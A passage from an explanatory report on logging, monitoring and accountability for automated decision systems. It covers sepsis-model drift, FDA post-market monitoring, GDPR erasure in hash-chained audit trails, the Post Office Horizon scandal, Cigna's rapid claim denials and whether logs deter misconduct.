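Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by testing the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. From March to August 2024, the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The same scores had AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three common definitions of sepsis. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a year could therefore see a sudden apparent drift in a model that hadn't changed, so the log should record which definition produced each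 outcome.

The group also calculated accuracy week by week and detected no drift. This suggests the model was stable, but five and a half months is too short to include a full year's seasons or many changes in hospital practice. The AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Part of the model's apparent skill therefore came from patients whom doctors were already worried about.

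Counting scores instead of patients changes the AUC as well as the number of false alerts. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they counted each patient once, and 0.62 when they counted each score. The 0.86 describes how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones over a whole stay. The 0.62 is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding what to do about the 15:00 alert.

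### Regulators start to look at devices in use

Most evidence about medical AI still predates its use in patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Three had been tested on results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

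In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks can't predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked developers and hospitals which measures they track, whether they use device logs or health records, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and proposed no new policy.

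On 18 August 2026 the FDA announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it also asks about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on healthcare safety. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that the results will go into public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely to appear soon. It is unclear whether the programme will include Epic's sepsis model, whose status as a device is unsettled.

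Detecting a fault helps only if someone is allowed to act on it. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, who has the authority to take it offline. He also doubts that a quick human glance at each result is much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital could check this by matching a log of overrides with outcomes.

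### One log or two

Engineers who watch for drift and auditors who investigate a complaint want different things from a log.

| | Audit trail | Monitoring log |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Every decision | A random sample is often enough |
| Contents | Everything needed to reconstruct one decision | Scores, versions and selected inputs, without names |
| Retention | As long as the law or a dispute requires | A few months of detail, plus the reference period for as long as the model is in use |
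| Access | Few people, whose access the system also logs | Any engineer who maintains the system |
| Changes | Must be detectable | Engineers may recalculate or reorganise the data |

Sampling causes trouble when an operator uses the same log to find faults and to measure drift. Solozobov suggests keeping minimal records of all decisions and fuller records of those that cross a threshold, which saves space and suits an auditor who mostly investigates unusual cases. To measure drift, the bank would also need full records for a random sample of ordinary applications.

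Logs may not be kept long enough to reveal faults or drift. Monitoring is one purpose of the logs required by the EU AI Act, but the Act's six-month minimum retention period would end long before most mortgage defaults appear.

The strongest reason to keep two logs is that they need different access rules. An engineer looking for the income fault needs thousands of records but not the applicants' names, and nobody who maintains the decision system should be able to edit its audit trail. The engineer did need the payslip figures for the replay, so the bank should have a procedure for releasing a limited set of full records and should record each release in the audit trail.

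Comparing two logs can also reveal errors in either one if different software writes them. The overnight job kept 41 refusals out of the bank's March audit trail, but a monitoring log on the model's own server would have counted them. A daily comparison of the two totals would have exposed the gap after the first night.

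## Can personal data be erased from a log that must not change?

A monitoring log can omit names, but an audit trail has to show what the operator decided about a particular person, so it contains personal data under the EU's GDPR. A firm must delete such data once it no longer needs them, and people can ask for erasure sooner. However, deleting a record from a hash chain makes verification fail, just as tampering would.

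### When the duty to keep comes first

Suppose the bank had refused its mortgage applicant in an EU country, and she then asked it to erase her file. The bank could decline if EU or member-state law required it to keep the data, or if it needed the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Other countries' laws don't count for the first exemption, so a US bank couldn't rely on it merely because Regulation B requires it to keep the file.

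The exemption covers only the data that the law requires, and only for as long as it requires them. EU rules against money laundering, for example, make firms keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The same rules wouldn't justify keeping the model's estimate of a borrower's risk. Once every such period has ended and a firm has no other need for the data, it has to delete them even if nobody asks.

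The most detailed official treatment of this conflict is *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. The board published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. It says firms should set a retention period for each piece of data according to its purpose, and shouldn't assume that the lifetime of the blockchain is an appropriate period. The board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and it warns that a firm may have to delete the whole chain if nobody planned for deletion.

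Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the GDPR does. Erasing a record from such a log is easier than erasing it from a blockchain, where every participant that holds a copy would have to delete it. The bank's witnesses hold only the log's size and a top hash, so the bank can delete a record without their help. It then has to show that the rest of the log is still intact.

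### A hash is not anonymous

A log that stores only hashes of personal data can still reveal the data. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can hash every possible input and see which one matches. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explained this in 2012 with Social Security numbers. They have nine digits, so there are only a billion of them, and he estimated that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

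By 2024, FTC staff put the time at "a matter of seconds". A current high-end gaming graphics card computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so the hashing alone would take about 0.04 seconds. A stronger hash function wouldn't help much, because there are so few possible inputs.

Someone who already has a list of candidates only needs to hash those, not every possible value. The FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

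Merkle-tree proofs can leak data in the same way. To prove that the refusal is record 3, the bank gives the applicant's lawyer the hash of record 4, which belongs to another borrower. Suppose each record holds only its number, the time to the second, a credit score, income to the nearest $100, debts to the nearest $10 and the result. With scores from 300 to 850, incomes up to $20,000 and debts up to $10,000, a record from a given day has about 19 trillion possible contents. The graphics card could hash them all in roughly 12 minutes, and the lawyer would learn the other borrower's finances from the one that matched.

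Kao's fixed-size records hide the length of an entry, but the basic design hashes each field without adding random data. If a field held only a blood pressure reading, someone with the hash could work out the reading by hashing each of about 23,000 plausible values and looking for a match. Kao's proofs cover tampering and consistency, not secrecy.

Whether a hash counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, would have firms judge anonymity from the position of each party that might receive the data. A hash that the bank can match to a customer may be anonymous to an independent witness that has no realistic way to do so. But if the witness processes the hash on the bank's behalf, the hash must be judged from the bank's position. The draft also lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among the parties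 a firm may have to consider, so weak security at the bank could undermine a claim that the hashes are anonymous.

The legal definition of personal data may change. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) said in July that the EU's legislators were considering a proposal to revise it, but that the Council, which represents national governments, had reportedly dropped the revision from its text.

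### Adding a secret value

The usual defence against guessing is a salt, a random value that software adds to the data before hashing. With a 16-byte salt, each Social Security number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible hashes, and the graphics card would need some 400 billion billion years to try the salts for a single number. Websites usually store a password's salt beside its hash, but in an audit trail the salt has to be secret, because anyone who has it needs to try only a billion numbers.

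A salted hash can serve as a commitment: a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. The bank can keep the decision record and its salt in an ordinary database and build the chain from commitments:

`c_i = H(salt_i || record_i)`

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || c_i)`

To check the refusal, an auditor computes the commitment from the record and its salt and compares it with the one in the log. To erase the refusal, the bank deletes the record and the salt but leaves the commitment. Every later hash still matches, because the bank computed the chain from the commitment, which hasn't changed. The same method works in a Merkle tree, where it also protects the borrower in the neighbouring leaf.

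The bank needs a different salt for each record. If all the records shared one salt, deleting it would make every record impossible to check, and keeping it would let someone work out the erased data by guessing. The bank also has to delete every copy of an erased record's salt, including those in backups. Until it does, the EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data.

Because retention periods differ, the bank could commit to each field separately and erase some before others. This works only if the remaining fields don't reveal the erased ones. If the bank erases the applicant's income but keeps her debts of $2,450 and her debt ratio of 45%, anyone can calculate that she earned about $5,400 a month.

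For commitments, the EDPB's guidelines refer to schemes that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the data. In the best-known one, Pedersen's, the commitment to a value v is:

`C = g^v × h^r`

Here g and h are fixed public values and r is a secret random number. For every possible credit score, there is some r that gives the same C, so after the bank deletes r, the commitment fits all scores equally well. However, the auditor can rely on the commitment only if nobody can work out how g and h are related. Anyone who did, which would be possible with a large quantum computer, could make a commitment to 641 pass as a commitment to 601. A bank that wants evidence to last for decades may therefore prefer salted hashes, although their secrecy depends on the hash function.

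### Destroying the key

Another remedy is to encrypt each record with its own key and later destroy the key. The encrypted record stays where it is, so the hashes still match, but nobody can read it. This works even where the operator can't delete the data. A hospital that has locked its records on WORM storage for ten years can still destroy the keys after five if the law turns out to require only five. Destroying the keys also makes old backups unreadable, provided the backups don't contain the keys.

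The hospital has to decide how much each key covers. One key per patient makes it easy to erase everything about that patient, including every sepsis score. But if the law still requires some of those records, the hospital can't destroy the key without losing them too. Separate keys for each kind of record and retention period avoid this problem, but they give the hospital many more keys to manage.

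Key destruction is weaker than deletion because the encrypted data still exist. Someone who copied the log could read it if the cipher proves flawed, and the EDPB notes that even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the chain lasts indefinitely. A forgotten copy of the key would make the record readable at once, and the hospital can't prove that no copy survives. It makes sense to keep data as sensitive as medical records outside the permanent log, where they can be deleted, and to use key destruction for copies that the hospital can't reach.

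### A marker in place of the record

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft, revised in August 2026, takes another approach. It bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores their hashes instead. When the operator erases an entry, the deletion marker that replaces it:

- keeps the entry's identifier, its time and its link to the entry before
- gives the date of deletion, the reason and the type of action deleted
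- stores the hash of the original entry
- keeps the original signature, if there was one, and preferably the "content fingerprint", an optional hash of the full inputs, outputs and reasoning

The marker's own hash doesn't match the link in the next entry, so the checking software compares that link with the stored hash instead.

The draft's statement that a content fingerprint "cannot be reversed to recover the original data" is too strong, because the fingerprint has no salt. It would be safe enough for a long conversation, but if a request contained only an identity number and some standard text, someone could guess the number and confirm it against the fingerprint years after the data was supposedly erased.

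The hash of the original entry may be safer, though apparently by accident. Entries can include a random value of at least 16 bytes to stop attackers from replaying old messages. The marker doesn't have to keep that value, so if the operator destroys every copy, this works like deleting a salt. But the value is optional, and it's unclear whether the fingerprint covers it.

Keeping the signature is also a mistake. An auditor can't check it using what remains, because the signature covers the original entry without the signature field, while the stored hash covers the entry with that field. But someone trying to guess the original contents could still use the signature to test each guess.

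An operator could fix most of this by salting the fingerprint and dropping the signature. It should also append an entry to the log for each deletion, with the number of the erasure request. The chain would then protect the stated reason for each deletion, and an auditor could compare the deletions with the requests customers made. Building the chain from commitments is simpler still, because the checking software never has to accept a broken link.

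### What erasure takes from an investigator

| Remedy | What the operator destroys | What an auditor can still check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, with the data outside the log | The data and the salt | That a record existed at this place in the log | A copy of the salt survives |
| Key destruction | The key | That nobody has altered the encrypted record | A copy of the key survives, or someone breaks the cipher |
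| Deletion marker | The entry, and the raw data kept elsewhere | The entry's place, time and type, and the stated reason | Remaining hashes allow guessing, or the reason is false |

None of these leaves enough to replay the decision. Without the applicant's score, income and debts, nobody can test whether model 4.2 gave 8.7% or whether a smaller debt would have changed the result. The EDPB accepts this loss for blockchains, saying that an anonymised entry has "lost all its semantics" and remains only so that others can verify the rest.

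Erasure can also bias statistics calculated from the remaining records. If refused applicants ask for erasure more often than successful ones, the refusal rate will be too low. The bank can keep monthly totals for large groups, which needn't identify anyone, but it can't later break them down by a category it didn't choose in advance. For example, totals by region wouldn't have revealed the error in two-week payslips.

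A bank accused of discrimination might benefit from granting erasure requests, because the deleted records could be evidence against it. The GDPR gives the applicant some protection by letting her ask a firm to keep data she needs for a legal claim when it would otherwise delete them. The bank could also offer her a copy of her record and its salt before deleting its own. She could then prove what the record contained by matching her copy to the commitment, and the bank would no longer hold her file.

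### A log worth stealing

The opposite danger is that the log keeps too much. A hospital that scores 500 patients every 15 minutes creates 48,000 records a day. If each record contains all the inputs, the log becomes a second copy of much of the patients' medical data, arranged by time and easy to search. A thief who couldn't break into the main record system might find the log less well guarded, especially if engineers use it to look for faults. Hash chains and witnesses offer no protection against copying, because they only detect changes to the log.

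The GDPR requires firms to process only the personal data they need for a purpose, and some details can be left out of a log with almost no loss to an investigator. If the sepsis model uses a patient's age, the log doesn't need a date of birth. The log can also use a code instead of a name, with the list that links codes to patients kept on another system.

Other ways of reducing the data in the log can make a decision harder to replay. The hospital could store a reference to each blood result instead of the result itself, but a replay would depend on the main system keeping the original value after a laboratory corrects it. Storing temperature as "38 to 39 degrees" could make it impossible to reproduce a score close to the threshold.

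The inputs for scores that raised no alert would show why the model missed a patient with sepsis, but they are tempting to delete because they make up most of the log. A hospital could keep full inputs for all patients until it knows who developed sepsis and has reviewed the missed cases. It could then delete the rest, except for a random sample and anything it needs for a complaint or must keep by law. If a family complained after the deletion about an alert that never came, the hospital might still have the score but be unable to explain it.

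## Does an intact log make anyone answerable?

A family suing over a missed sepsis case, or an applicant who suspects a bank of discrimination, wants someone to explain the decision and put things right if it was wrong. A reliable log helps explain the decision, but it can go unread for years while the operator carries on as before.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which needn't be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries can't fine anyone but still get people compensation, and bad publicity can end a career. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. A bank also wouldn't become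 accountable just by publishing all its records, because no particular body would have to examine them.

The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divides the work into establishing facts, assigning causes and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct, and being able to punish it. A log mainly helps with the facts. For the refused mortgage, it leaves four gaps:

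- *A responsible person.* The decision record identifies model 4.2 and shows no override, but it doesn't name the executive who answers for mortgage refusals.
- *A standard.* The record contains the 43% limit on debts, but not what would make 43% a fair limit.
- *A reader.* The record is on the bank's servers, where the applicant can't see it.
- *A consequence.* If someone does find an error, the log doesn't oblige the bank to reopen the case.

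### One rule for everyone

Cryptography can help an operator prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, which is part of a standard for holding it answerable. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) calls this "procedural regularity" and argues that an operator should be able to prove it without publishing the rule, because publication could expose a lender's trade secrets or help tax cheats avoid an audit. Publishing the rule also wouldn't show that the operator had followed it in a particular case.

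For the bank, their method would work like this:

1. Before it sees any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, A, to its decision policy, including model 4.2 and the rules.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the inputs, B, and another to the result, C.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in A to the inputs in B gives the result in C.
4. If an applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal what it committed to and check that everything matches.

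Anyone can see that A is the same for every decision, so the bank can't invent a harsher rule for one applicant after reading her file, or replace the rule with a less incriminating one before a trial.

The article's main example is the lottery through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same result. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors produced the wrong winners. Kroll and colleagues propose that the government commit to its software and the list of applications in advance, then start the draw from a random number it doesn't control. They acknowledge that it would be harder to prove that every entry belonged to a real applicant, since the operator could add fake entries.

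The method suits the visa lottery because a statute sets the rule and the dispute is over whether officials followed it, whereas a lender writes its own rule. Kroll and colleagues point out that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it good policy, and that proving software meets its specification leaves open whether the specification is lawful. If the bank refused 84 people because of the district they lived in, all 84 proofs would be valid, but they would show only that the bank had discriminated consistently.

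A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a secret policy has a particular property, such as giving the same credit score if the applicant's gender is reversed. This would expose a model that used gender directly, but the proof covers only the property tested. Suppose the bank ignores income from part-time jobs, which more women than men have. Reversing the gender on an application changes nothing, so the bank passes the test while refusing more women. Regulation B forbids lenders to exclude income because it comes from part-time work, so the policy would also be illegal.

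Kim (2017) objects more broadly in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. That is right, but the proofs are still useful. With them, a critic can be sure that the bank used the policy she is attacking, which she might otherwise spend months trying to establish.

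### Who gets to read the log

Kroll and colleagues point out that people who check only their own decisions will miss many problems. A person whom the operator favoured, for example, has no reason to complain. Someone has to look across many decisions, and the people with the best access aren't always those with the strongest reason to look. For the refused mortgage in the United States, the position is roughly this:

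| Reader | Access to the decision record | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's internal auditors | Full | Report to the board |
| The bank's supervisor | Full, during an examination | Order changes or impose penalties |
| A court | Through disclosure, if the applicant sues | Award damages |
| The applicant | Only the reasons for refusal, unless she sues | Complain, sue or apply elsewhere |
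| Journalists and researchers | Usually none | Publicise a pattern, if they can find one |

The supervisor can see every record but is unlikely to open application 4417 unless someone complains about it. The applicant must sue before she can see the record, though she would read every line of it, and without it she may not know whether she has a case.

Outside auditors face the same difficulty. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who audit such systems or build the tools. Of these tools, 184 helped set standards, mostly through statements of principle and checklists, and 116 measured performance. Only 13 supported advocacy, which includes organising affected people and finding legal precedents, and two helped auditors communicate their results. The group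 searched mainly in English and found its interviewees through professional contacts, so the exact counts matter less than the large difference between the first two categories and the last two.

Only 12 tools gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and for-profit firms had built three quarters of them. One auditor complained that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about their technology. A journalist preferred to collect a system's outputs from outside, because inside access can give an investigator a very limited view. But in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of outside researchers who were studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated.

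An auditor who has access to a log may still not understand it. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which ones to join. The group found no audit tools designed for this. An operator could save an outside reader weeks by keeping a plain description of every field with the log, including when its meaning changed.

In their later work on audit trails for language models, Ojewale and colleagues warn that these trails can move the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies. They ask who should control access to the trail, and recommend that it also record who has inspected it. In a dispute, an operator could hardly claim that nobody knew of a problem if this record showed that its own staff had read the relevant entries months before a patient died.

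### The Post Office's audit data

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm can follow when the wrong party controls access. From 1999 the Post Office gave its branches Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

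For Horizon's audit trail, Fujitsu archived each branch's transactions and system events, computed a checksum for every file (a short value that serves much the same purpose as a hash), and recomputed it when retrieving the file. This was a reasonable way to detect damage or careless changes to the archive, but the archive also preserved Horizon's mistakes.

In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls many times. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts, and that in the older version of Horizon these could look like the subpostmaster's own. An auditor who checked only the checksums would have missed both problems.

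Subpostmasters could see recent transactions on their own terminals, going back up to about two months. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for anything older or more detailed, under a contract that covered a limited number of requests a year. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found serious failures of investigation and disclosure. In many of the cases, the Post Office had never obtained the audit data. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which would have been more useful to the defence than the transactions. The claimants got it only in the civil litigation, after the Post Office resisted handing it over.

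The law of evidence made Horizon's records harder to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement, which lawyers had found burdensome in routine cases. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon was reliable, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

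In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists offered the government a sensible alternative. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages changes and security. The mortgage applicant would then learn that release 7.3 of the bank's software had miscalculated some incomes, even if another release had handled her application.

In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions, but it left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible reforms between January and April 2025. One problem is that a test strict enough for Horizon could also delay every prosecution that relied on a text message or a breathalyser. By mid-2025 the ministry had not announced a replacement, and the police had identified suspects in their own investigation of the scandal but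 had charged nobody.

### What a certified hash proves in court

Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let parties in US federal courts show that a copy of electronic data is genuine by supplying a certificate from a qualified person. That person will usually have compared the copy's hash with the original's. Before the rule, a party might have had to bring a technician to court to explain the comparison, even when nobody seriously doubted the copy. The other side must still get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

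The certificate establishes only that the copy is authentic, meaning that it is what the party presenting it claims. The committee that drafted the rule noted that an opponent can still object on other grounds, such as relevance or hearsay. A record based on a misread payslip could get a valid certificate.

A companion rule, 902(13), covers computer-generated records. The certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result, which comes closer to certifying the contents. But it only satisfies the authentication requirement, and a jury can still disbelieve the record.

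The rule against hearsay may also prevent a party from using a record as evidence that its contents are true. Courts make an exception for records that a business made at the time of the events recorded, as part of its regular activity, unless the opponent shows that the source or method was untrustworthy. The opponent therefore has to find the weakness, as in England, but in a US civil case she can demand documents and question the bank's staff under oath before trial.

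The federal judiciary's proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the stricter reliability standards for expert witnesses to certain machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. If the bank relied in court on model 4.2's estimate that the applicant had an 8.7% risk of default, it might have to show that the model used sufficient data and reliable methods, and a hash would not help it do that.

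### A doctor's approval in 1.2 seconds

Sometimes the person a log records as responsible had hardly any part in the decision. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into Cigna, a large US health insurer, based partly on the company's internal records. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

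According to the investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even at two minutes a claim, they would have needed 10,000 hours.

Cigna disputes this account. It calls PxDx a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and points out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Some of them sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had denied claims without the individual medical review it owed them. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, not whether Cigna had broken the law.

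An auditor who looked at one denial might find a doctor's name, a time and a decision, and conclude that a qualified person had reviewed the claim. Only the times across thousands of denials suggest otherwise. Batch approval makes the average harder to interpret, since a doctor might study one claim and then sign 49 similar ones. Even so, an average of 1.2 seconds leaves very little time for study.

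An operator can make the log more useful by recording whether the reviewer opened the file, which documents they looked at and for how long. The override rate is also informative if the operator knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Suppose later checks show that 3% of the bank's automated refusals were mistakes, and loan officers overturn 0.1% of refusals. Even if every override was correct, the officers caught at most one mistake in 30. Without the 3% figure, the low override rate could mean that the model was rarely wrong.

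Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical clinic, where a language model drafts notes after each visit and doctors are supposed to check them. Months later, the safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The investigators need to know which version of the model wrote the drafts and how often doctors accepted them with minimal changes, but a signature on the note would not show either.

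Formal approval can also shift blame onto the wrong person. A nurse who has a few seconds for each sepsis alert and no power to change the threshold may be the only person named in the log, even though the managers who chose the threshold and the staffing levels had far more influence on the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

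In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, questioned the value of putting a person in the loop. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

The EU AI Act also addresses the risk of nominal review. Its article on human oversight covers whether the people responsible have the competence and authority to intervene, and their tendency to trust a machine too much. Beshane, whose prototype issues signed receipts for AI decisions, notes that logging can support this oversight but doesn't satisfy the requirement on its own.

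### Someone to answer for the system

If a quick approval isn't enough, the operator needs to name someone with real authority before anything goes wrong. Companies find this difficult because many people contribute to an automated decision. In the bank's income error, a programmer wrote the faulty conversion, a tester didn't try payslips for two-week periods, a manager approved the release, and nobody was monitoring refusal rates by pay period. Each could fairly blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

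The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would record three kinds of human decision alongside the technical events. An *approval* authorises an action, such as putting release 7.3 into use. A *waiver* allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each entry would include its owner, reason, scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. A bank could block any release without a recorded approval.

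With such a trail, an investigator could tell whether the manager had seen a full set of test results or had waived part of the testing to meet a deadline. This is an improvement on searching through old emails. But Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so people still have to judge who was responsible. A manager can also approve a software release as hastily as a doctor can sign off on the denial of a claim.

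Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, legally requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in an area that a manager runs, regulators can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Regulators have penalised an individual over a failure of technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank was supervising its main supplier properly, and in particular had not sufficiently questioned the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The fine was small next to the £48.65 million that regulators had imposed on the bank, but it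 established that pointing to a supplier's assurances is not an adequate defence.

What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when the manager can't fully predict the model's behaviour. Writing in Investment Week in November 2026, the lawyer David Rundle argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Other regulators are firm that the company is responsible, which is the easier question. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the British data protection regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. That prevents a bank from blaming its software, but it doesn't settle which of its executives should be held accountable.

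### Do logs deter misconduct?

Even with these gaps, logs can be useful because people behave differently when they expect someone to check. Bovens notes that accountability is also preventive, because people who know they will have to explain themselves can anticipate the questions.

Good experimental evidence from outside computing supports this. In a study published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken examined more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. When officials told some villages in advance that auditors would certainly come, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. To measure the missing share, Olken had engineers estimate what each finished road should have cost. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

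In a 2022 study at a large US medical centre, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught looking at patient records without authorisation. About half received an email warning, and 2% of them did it again, compared with 40% of those who received no warning. The log had recorded both groups' access, so the difference came from learning that someone had read it.

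We don't know whether the same holds for the companies that run AI systems. Ojewale and colleagues list this as a question for future field experiments. Deterrence will probably be weak where reviews are rare. If a supervisor checks a random one in 200 overrides and a loan officer falsifies ten, the supervisor has about a 5% chance of checking at least one of the ten, however good the log is.

Logs can also make people liable years later, even if nobody reads them at the time. The 1.2-second figure came from Cigna's own records. The subpostmasters won in 2019 largely because Fujitsu had documented Horizon's faults, presumably so its staff could fix them. An operator that kept poorer records might have been harder to challenge.

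This gives a company an incentive to keep as little as possible, which the law only partly counters. If a party to a US federal lawsuit loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved, and did so to keep it from the other side, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Kroll and colleagues suggest similarly treating a company that can't or won't open its own commitment. If a witness held the commitment, the company couldn't avoid the presumption by claiming that the record never existed. But the presumption doesn't apply to a record that the company never made, or that it lawfully deleted before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.
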